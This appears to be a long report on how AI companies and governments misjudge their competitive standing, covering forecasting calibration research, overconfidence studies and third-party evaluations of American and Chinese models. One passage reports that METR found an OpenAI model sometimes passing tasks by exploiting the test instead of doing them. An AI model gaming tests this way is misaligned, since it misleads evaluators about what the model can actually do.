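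Groves's reasoning was a typical inside view. He took the steps that had been hard for the Americans and asked how much harder each would be in a poor country ruined by war. Gordin thinks that Groves identified the right obstacles, since the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry did slow the work. But Groves left out Stalin, who could force a starving country to put the bomb first and take factories from Eastern Europe to help build it. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project, although he knew more about them than most people. The physicists forecast more accurately partly because they paid less attention to obstacles that Stalin could overcome, so their success is weak evidence that they understood the Soviet Union better.

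In 1945, a forecaster taking the outside view of the Soviet bomb program would have had only two serious attempts to compare it with. The Americans had succeeded in three and a half years, and the Germans had failed. If the Soviets had started in August 1945 and worked at the American pace, they would have had a bomb in early 1949, a few months before they actually did. A forecaster who chose the German case would have said the Soviets might never have one. We know now that the American case was the better guide, but nobody in 1945 could have drawn a distribution from two outcomes.

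Still, even one success would have been a useful check on the longest forecasts. Anyone who predicted twenty years was claiming that the Soviets would take almost six times as long as the Americans, even though the Americans had already proved that a bomb would work. No country has since built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

The CIA had little evidence about the Soviet programme, but in October 1946 it judged that the Soviets would probably produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. It kept roughly to that estimate until the first Soviet test. In September 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the probable one. After the test, according to the National Security Archive, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter said that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months". That was generous, since the test came about ten months before the CIA's earliest date and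 almost four years before its probable date. Some members of Congress did not accept his defence.

Each armed service's forecast suited its own interests. The Air Force, which would deliver American nuclear bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon. The Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete in a nuclear war, expected it much later. Both found facts to support their view, which was easier because few people said exactly what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" might mean knowing how to make one, testing one or owning enough of them to fight a war.

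The same vagueness let people keep making the same forecast without ever being right. People who said "five years" in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the present. An AI company can likewise go on believing that it is "six months ahead", however close its rivals get, unless its staff commit to a dated forecast on a named test.

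## Scoring past judgments and giving feedback

Once a forecast has a date and a named test, someone can score it and show the forecaster the result. Suppose that in January a strategist at an AI company gives her company's next model a 90% chance of beating a rival's on a programming test at the end of June. She also records a few dozen other forecasts, such as whether the rival will release a model by March. As the dates pass, a colleague marks each forecast true or false, groups them by the probability she gave and shows her how often each group came true. If only 12 of her 20 forecasts at 90% came true, she learns that when she says 90%, the chance has been about 60%. She then makes new forecasts, and her colleague scores those too.

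A little algebra shows how much this can help. If she says $q$ for events that happen a fraction $p$ of the time, her average Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The strategist scores 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, which she can remove by saying 60% instead of 90%. That would improve her score to 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time. The first term depends on how well she can tell likely events from unlikely ones, which takes knowledge of the rival.

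### The officials who were 90% sure

The largest public study of such judgments by security officials is Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took a survey while studying at one of four defence colleges in North America and Europe. Each survey listed 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true. They made 63,130 judgments in all.

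When participants gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. They had useful knowledge, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out its benefit to their scores. Being less certain of every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

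The wording of the question also affected the answers. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should sum to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110% and exceeded 100% for 244 of them. The officials had no stake in most of these questions, so the sum can exceed 100% even without vanity. A minister who asks "What is the chance that we are ahead in AI?" may therefore get a higher figure than by asking for the chance that the rival is ahead and subtracting it from 100%. Friedman advises dividing the probability among all the possibilities at once.

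He also tested a quick remedy. Before the survey, 689 officials read an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, with a graph of the errors, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The readers spent an average of two minutes on the explanation and scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others.

That closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. By Friedman's estimate, 91% of the gain came from lower certainty, so there is little sign that the readers got better at telling true statements from false ones. The text described other people's errors. Officials received feedback on their own errors after the survey, but each took only one survey, so the study cannot show whether personal feedback helps or whether the effect of the two minutes of reading lasted.

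Friedman advises treating a 90% judgment as closer to 60%. This would suit most of the people he surveyed, but it could harm an organisation whose forecasts are already cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The analysts were good at separating likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was underconfidence.

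The two findings may both be right. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, whereas the Canadian forecasts came from an office's normal work, and Friedman suggests that office procedures may reduce individual overconfidence and even overcorrect it. An organisation therefore has to score its own forecasts before deciding which way to adjust them. It can then adjust them by arithmetic, without retraining anyone. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, making the Canadian forecasts more extreme removed much of their bias, but intelligence agencies have rarely considered doing this.

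Friedman reports that American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their accuracy, partly because it might expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group he surveyed said this kind of feedback was new to them. But there is some evidence that judgments about rivals can improve. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in American National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were very overconfident at first and became more accurate over the years.

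### How long does training last?

The Good Judgment Project, a team of university researchers, followed its forecasters for much longer. It competed in four forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their answers as news came in. The researchers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, less than an hour of training on common biases, using reference classes and averaging independent estimates.

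Trained forecasters had Brier scores 10 to 12% better than untrained ones in the first two tournaments, and 6 to 7% better in the last two. They kept their advantage until the end of each tournament, about nine months later. The project revised the training every year, so these results do not show whether the benefit of a single session would last longer than nine months. The results also come only from people who attempted more than 30 questions, who were probably more motivated than the average employee sent on a course.

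Everyone in the tournaments could see their score and rank, so feedback alone cannot explain the trained group's advantage. Both groups improved during a tournament, but people who had taken part the year before did not score significantly better than newcomers. Practice and scores seem to have helped people within a set of questions, but the benefit did not clearly carry over to the next set.

The volunteers were also much less overconfident than Friedman's officials. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, while statements the officials gave a 95% chance were true 62% of the time. The volunteers chose their own questions and had time to look things up, so the officials' errors partly reflect the conditions of the survey. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a smaller test in which 153 business students made forecasts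 about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training reduced their overconfidence, but the researchers advised caution because the effect was small.

### Managers who saw their rank every quarter

Forecasters in these studies had little reason to care whether a missile test took place. People do care about their own standing, and regular feedback can fail to correct their judgments of it. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied the store managers of a food and drink chain. Every quarter the company ranked all its managers by profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review, and paid bonuses by rank. The median bonus was about 22% of a quarter's base salary. Each manager received the full ranking and discussed it with a superior.

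In late 2015 the researchers asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and paid them about $22 for a correct guess. They compared each guess with a statistical prediction based on the manager's past ranks. By this measure, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% were underconfident. On average, managers placed themselves about ten percentage points too high in the ranking. Managers who had been through many rankings overplaced themselves just as often.

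The managers also had to recall their rank from a quarter whose results they had seen about two months earlier. Top performers remembered accurately, but the others often made mistakes, mostly in their own favour. Managers who remembered too high a rank were especially likely to predict too high a rank. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* reports the same pattern among investors, who both distorted and forgot their poor returns. Those with the most flattering memories traded more.

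Neither study proves that false memories cause overconfidence, because a wish to think well of oneself could produce both. Huffman and colleagues also found that overconfident managers ran their stores no worse than the others, so their error may have done them little harm. The consequences could be much worse for an AI company that skips safety tests because it misjudges its rank.

### Showing people their own errors

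A written record would fix overconfidence if bad memory were its only cause. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in the preliminary paper *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, tested this on about 1,000 business owners in Utah, who forecast their sales every month for 13 months. In the control group, which received no help, the median owner overestimated the next month's growth by five percentage points, which would compound to almost 80% over a year. These owners also misremembered their errors, recalling a median error of zero.

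A second group of owners saw a reminder of their past forecast errors every month but remained as overconfident as before. Yang and colleagues think that these owners could no longer believe their forecasts had been right, so they blamed events beyond their control instead. Blaming outside events for poor results was strongly linked with overestimation among these owners, but had no clear link with it in the control group.

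A third group answered monthly questions that led them to state a theory of why their business would succeed and then test it against evidence. Owners who put more effort into testing overestimated less. Those who put more effort into stating the theory became less sure that their estimates were precise but overestimated more, perhaps because the questions encouraged them to think about how their business was special. The researchers measured effort by how much owners chose to write, so the method may do little for people who don't want to use it. The experiment measured overestimation, but not how owners ranked themselves against competitors.

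An AI company could use the same approach when its model loses a comparison it expected to win. Its engineers might say that the rival model had been trained on the test questions. If so, the rival's advantage should disappear on new questions, and the company can write down that prediction and check it. If the rival wins by the same margin, the engineers can no longer use that excuse, but they may find another, such as the rival company's larger supply of chips.

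### Which information corrects the error?

*Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which people find new excuses when they lose old ones. The person in the model overrates her ability, never changes her mind about it, and reasons correctly about everything else. Success depends on ability, luck and outside forces that shift success from some groups to others. The model is about prejudice between social groups, but the same reasoning can apply to companies.

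Take a researcher at an AI company who overrates her own ability by 10 points. She suspects that chip suppliers favour a rival company of the same size, which costs everyone at her company some success and gives the rival's staff the same amount. Her results are worse than she expects, so she concludes that the suppliers are more biased than they are. Her colleagues deal with the same suppliers, so she decides that they are better than their results suggest, and that the rival's staff are worse. In this simple case, the size of all three errors is

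$$\frac{v_f}{v_f + v_r} \times 10$$

where $v_f$ is the variance (the amount of random error) in her information about the suppliers, and $v_r$ is the variance that luck adds to her own results. If the two are equal, each error is 5 points.

| Information she has | Error about the suppliers' favouritism | Error about her colleagues | Error about the rival's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +5 | +5 | −5 |
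| Many more results of the same kind | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| More reliable data on the rival's successes | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Information about the suppliers that is four times as precise | +2 | +2 | −2 |

At the start she overrates her colleagues relative to the rival's staff by 10 points. Better data on the rival's successes doesn't help, because she can attribute any success to the suppliers' favouritism. Better information about the suppliers does help, because it limits how much she can blame on them. Learning the true ability of one engineer at the rival would also help, because she could then work out from his results how much the suppliers' favour is worth.

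This seems to conflict with Moore and Small's finding that accurate information about other people's performance reduces misplacement, but the errors they studied can arise simply because people know too little about others. The researcher in the model already has plenty of information about everyone, and her error comes from a belief about herself that no evidence will change. Someone trying to correct an organisation's view of its standing would need to know which of these problems it has.

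Removing one excuse can also strengthen another. Suppose the researcher also suspects that the designers of a popular test favour the rival, to the same extent and with equally unreliable information. Her errors about the suppliers and the test designers are now 3.3 points each. If her information about the suppliers becomes four times as precise, her error about them falls to 1.1, but her error about the test designers rises to 4.4. If her information about both becomes four times as precise, both errors fall to 1.7. A company reviewing a defeat should therefore list all the outside causes its staff might blame and investigate them together.

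In another version of the model, she is overconfident because she misreads evidence about herself, and she can learn a little. More reliable results lower her opinion of herself but increase her other errors, because she can blame less on bad luck and so blames the suppliers more. With comparable numbers, cutting $v_r$ to a quarter reduces her overestimation of herself from 10 points to 8.3, but it increases her error about the suppliers from 5 to 6.7 and her overplacement of her colleagues from 10 to 13.3. The evidence from mountain runners suggested that people who wrongly think they are ahead should measure themselves more accurately. If the model is right, this could backfire unless they also examine their excuses.

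The model assumes that people are completely unable to revise their view of themselves, which is true of few people. Heidhues and colleagues point to findings about social groups that fit its predictions, but they did not test it on companies. The model could explain the Utah result, because a reminder of past errors gave the owners no new information about the outside events they blamed.

### AI systems as advisers

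Leaders can also ask an AI system how far ahead they are. It has no career to protect, but it may still be overconfident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten language models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning.

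Only one side can win a debate, so the models' average estimate of their own chance of winning should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches, when neither model had seen the other's arguments, and 83.3% after the final ones. By then, both models put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more from person to person.

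A strong model may have good reason to expect to beat a weak one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Even when prompts described the opponent as equally capable, the models' average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate. When the prompts also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at the correct 50.0% but still rose to 57.1% by the end.

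The models gave all these estimates before any verdict, so the experiment does not show whether they would learn from being scored. They were also arguing for a side, and a model asked for a neutral assessment might be less biased. But a chief executive who asks a model to argue that her company leads, and then asks how likely that is, has set up something close to Prasad and Nguyen's debate. She should ask for the probability in a separate session.

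Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models, or models built for step-by-step reasoning, were less overconfident. Much stronger models have come out since, and their confidence may be quite different. A company can find out by scoring its AI adviser and its strategist in the same way on the same dated questions. The questions need to concern events after the model's training data ends, or the model may remember the answers. The company also needs to start a new record whenever it changes models, since a good score for the old model is weak evidence about its replacement.

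Friedman's paired questions offer a quicker check. The company can ask the model in one session for the chance that the company's system will have the higher score on a named test at the end of the year, and in another session for the chance that the rival's system will. A sum well above 100% would show overconfidence, but a model whose answers sum to exactly 100% could still be wrong about who will lead.

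## Evaluation by third parties

A leader who doubts the estimates of her staff and her AI adviser can ask for a third-party evaluation, in which an organization that built neither her company's model nor the rival's measures what each can do. The evaluator has no model of its own to defend, and it can run the same tests on both models.

### From a score to a gap in months

The evaluator first chooses tasks that every model must attempt, such as fixing bugs in real software. It then gives each model the same elicitation, meaning the effort and tools used to get a model's best performance. For example, every model gets the same number of attempts, the same software for operating a computer and the same limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The evaluator combines the results into one score per model, then finds when the frontier, the best models of the day, first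 reached the follower's score. The capability gap in months is the time from that date to the follower's release.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 153, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. If a Chinese company released a model with the same score on 18 July 2026, that model would be eight months behind the frontier.

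Scores rarely match so exactly. If the Chinese model scores 152, it falls between Gemini 3 Pro and the previous best model, an OpenAI model released on 7 October 2025 that scored 151. The gap is eight months if the evaluator counts from Gemini 3 Pro, and more than nine if it counts from the OpenAI model. The evaluator could also fit a smooth line to the leaders' scores and count from the date the line passed 152. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers the line because it favours neither side, but admits that the result depends on the kind of line and that a line hides sudden changes of pace.

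The scores also have margins of error. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6, putting it five months behind. But its margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At 148.4, it would be at least eight months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August. At 159.3, it would have been ahead of every model then on the market. The uncertainty about the gap is probably smaller than this range suggests, since some of the error is likely to push all the scores in the same direction.

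The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines its results with a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task at the same time. It can therefore compare models that have taken partly different tests. On CAISI's scale, the chance that a model with score $s$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ is

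$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-s)/400}}$$

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI published its first comparison of American and Chinese AI models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model won on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. In November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model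 at the time of its release, but behind the leading American ones.

CAISI put a number of months on the gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It found the model about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Some of CAISI's scores help to explain the difference:

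| Test | Available to the public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing faults in software | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model was within five points of Opus 4.6 on the public science and software tests, but 16 or 17 points behind on the two private tests. One explanation is that its training data included public test questions or very similar material. But the model was also 14 points behind on the cybersecurity challenges, which are public. So the choice of benchmarks probably matters too, since a test on which every model scores around 90% can't separate them by much. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results,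 whereas a developer can choose which results to publish.

The next major Chinese model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, whereas the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test.

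In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured GLM-5.2's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

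Another estimate for GLM-5.2 uses an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts back to the first closed model with at least the same score. The five estimates range from just over three months to almost seven:

| Who measured it | Subject | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 |
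| CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 |
| AISI | Cyber, long attack | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |

A company that needs five months for safety testing would have time on some of these estimates and not on others.

AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones overall, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. For Chinese models, both open and closed, Epoch AI reports that the gap has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023.

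### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. AISI and Epoch AI's four-month figure compare open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares China with the United States. A country can also be close behind in mathematics but far behind in cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and found a larger gap for GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, than Epoch AI's general index had shown for open models in the spring.

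The conversion from scores into months can matter just as much. Epoch AI also expressed its four-month gap as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Timing may explain part of the discrepancy. A gap in months, measured on the day the follower releases its model, stays fixed until the follower's next release, but the gap in points grows whenever the leader improves.

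Test questions that leak onto the internet make followers look better than they are. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often access Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may run them badly.

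CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Similar adjustments might have helped on other tasks. AISI made no special effort to improve open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the true gap in cyber skills may be a little smaller than it reported.

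Scores can also change because the evaluator revises its index. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index. That autumn, the leading Chinese model was the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro with 47, while Anthropic's best model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The Chinese score was lower because Artificial Analysis had revised its method and added benchmarks on which Chinese models did slightly worse, not because Moonshot's models had become worse. A leader who compared the July and autumn scores would wrongly conclude that China was going backwards.

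### Can a government judge its own country's rival?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and CAISI's own mission includes helping the United States lead in AI. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The tests showed an American lead but included no standard for how large a lead counts as domination. Lutnick credited President Trump's AI plan for the evaluation and used the result to warn against relying on foreign AI.

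CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its numbers. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavorable to American companies. Its four-month estimate for GLM-5.2's cyber skills also matches AISI's. That agreement would be stronger evidence if AISI were more independent, but it belongs to an allied government and sometimes runs tests jointly with CAISI. Outsiders also cannot check the results of CAISI's private programming test, because CAISI keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

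A government evaluator could also be tempted to exaggerate a rival's strength, as Team B did with the Soviet Union, since a bigger threat can justify a bigger budget. The easiest protection is to have organizations with different interests run the tests. An American agency, a British one and a non-profit such as Epoch AI are less likely to share a motive for distorting the results, though they could still miss the same things about Chinese models.

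### When the test itself misleads

On some tests, a model's score depends heavily on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and handles the model's replies. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other companies' models.

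Neither harness is right for every comparison. The standard harness treats every company alike, but it may hold back a model that its developer built to work with other software. Suppose one company's model scores 60% with the standard harness and 70% with the company's own harness, while a rival's model scores 50% with the standard harness and 90% with the rival's own. The first company leads on the standard harness, but customers who use each model with its developer's software will get better results from the rival. If the first company sees only the standard scores, it will overplace itself.

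Cheating is harder to deal with. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Counting them as successes credits the model with skills it didn't show, but counting them all as failures may underestimate it, since it might have managed some of the tasks without cheating.

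METR did not consider the results robust and says its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The choice of rule can still reverse a ranking. A rival whose model never cheated and had a horizon of 50 hours would be far ahead under one rule and far behind under the other. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, going from 11 hours to 270 would take about a year and a half.

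Outside tests, like Epoch AI's record of past leaders, usually cover only released models. Suppose public tests put a Chinese company eight months behind an American one. If the American company's best internal model is five months ahead of what it has released, and the Chinese company's is only one month ahead, the gap between their best internal models is twelve months. If those leads are reversed, the gap is four months. An evaluator who sees only the public models cannot tell the two cases apart.

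### Outside evaluators within the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can test models before release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay about slowing AI development to a safer speed. He proposed that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, that the industry coordinate, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

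Neither company seems to have published results from an embedded evaluator in the weeks that followed. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor can also check whether a company follows its safety rules without knowing how its models compare with those of other companies.

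An embedded evaluator could correct a belief about relative standing only if it worked in both companies, ran the same tests at about the same time and had permission to report the comparison. It might tell each company only whether the rival's best internal model was more than three months behind, without revealing how that model worked. Companies can also test each other's public models, but that leaves out the unreleased ones. The evaluator would depend on the companies for access, which could make it reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. The pledges also don't cover Chinese companies, so they would not help resolve the largest unknown in Washington's estimates.

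### The Pentagon's testing office

In 1983, Congress created an independent testing office in the US Defense Department, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, because the armed services had too much influence over the testing of weapons they wanted to buy. The office oversees realistic trials and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on it.

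The office's work can change a leader's decision. In 1985 Defense Secretary Weinberger cancelled the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after trials showed that it added too little protection. The government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. Part of the problem was the gun's capability relative to Soviet helicopters, which could by then fire missiles from beyond its range. But the office mostly tests whether an American weapon does what the Pentagon needs, not whether a rival's is better, so its work corrects overestimation more directly than overplacement.

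In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require or that other offices duplicated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported on the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. Staff also had trouble getting test data for about two months when the department stopped work on a support contract.

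GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a faulty weapon that had gone undetected because of the cuts. Much of its evidence came from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs. Still, the office kept its legal independence but lost the people who could use it. An AI evaluator could likewise have the right to inspect a company's models but no staff who understand a new kind of cyberattack well enough to test for it.

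### What outside measurement does for managers

Research on ordinary companies shows that self-assessment can be poor when nobody checks it. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007) used telephone interviews with managers to score 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers rated each company from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking production and dealing with poor performers. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how well the company was doing. Companies with higher scores were more productive and profitable.

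In the surveys that grew out of this work, interviewers also asked managers to rate how well run their company was, excluding their own performance. Most rated it above average, but the ratings had little relation to the interviewers' scores or the company's results. Arithmetic can correct consistent overconfidence, but telling well-run companies from badly run ones that rate themselves about the same requires a new measurement.

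In the field experiment *The Value of Competitor Information*, Hyunjin Kim studied 3,218 personal care businesses, such as beauty salons, and gave a randomly chosen group their competitors' prices. Many owners had not known these prices, though they could easily have found them out, and Kim attributed this mainly to inattention. The businesses that received the prices were more likely to change their own, and their prices moved closer to their competitors'.

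The experiment passes the test on decisions, because the owners acted on what they learned. But a price is a simple fact, and an owner can accept that a competitor charges $5 less without thinking less of her own salon. Evidence that a competitor's AI model is better is easier to dispute and may be much less welcome. Kim's result still suggests that publishing an evaluation is not enough, because busy leaders may never look at it unless somebody shows them the comparison.

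### Has an AI evaluation changed a leader's mind?

There does not seem to be a documented case in which a named AI executive or senior official estimated the gap, saw a third-party evaluation and then publicly revised the estimate because of it. The available evidence concerns the general mood and is inconsistent.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. If so, measurements had supported their beliefs. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third in its index, at about the level of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was less than three months old, so the gap now looked small.

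A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was less alarming. The evaluators asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

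The two accounts are compatible, because building a web page and breaking into a network are different skills. The evaluators could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark, so they gave no gap in months. thezvi reports in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the trend for Chinese models. Anyone who concluded in July that the American lead had vanished was probably too pessimistic, but it is not known whether the later tests reassured them.

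Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that such tests persuade anyone. She writes that evaluations consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or about to win. When she asked how large a lead would let America slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks people focus on China's electricity supply, its engineers or its use of AI in industry instead of the measured gap, and that they often mistake ambitious government plans for results.

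Qian relies on her own conversations and reading, not a survey, and she is arguing against the view she describes. Some of the people she criticises may accept the measured gap and worry about something it leaves out, such as what China will be able to build in five years. No new score would change that worry. But if Qian is right, much of Washington is underestimating the American lead, which is the opposite of the error Lutnick's statement encourages. A measured gap of eight months could correct both views if the people who hold them first said how many months they thought the gap was.

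## Exchanging information with a rival

An outside evaluator can compare the models that two companies have released, but each company knows far more about its own unreleased models than outsiders do. The companies could learn about each other by trading information. The American and Soviet governments exchanged information about their nuclear weapons, and competing businesses exchange information about costs and quality.

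### How an exchange works

In arms control, an exchange usually has four steps:

1. The two sides agree what to count and how. Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, a bomber counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry.
2. Each side declares its numbers for the same date.
3. Each side checks some of the other's declarations, for example by choosing a base at short notice and counting the warheads on one missile.
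4. A joint commission takes up any discrepancies, which may be lies, mistakes or different readings of the counting rules.

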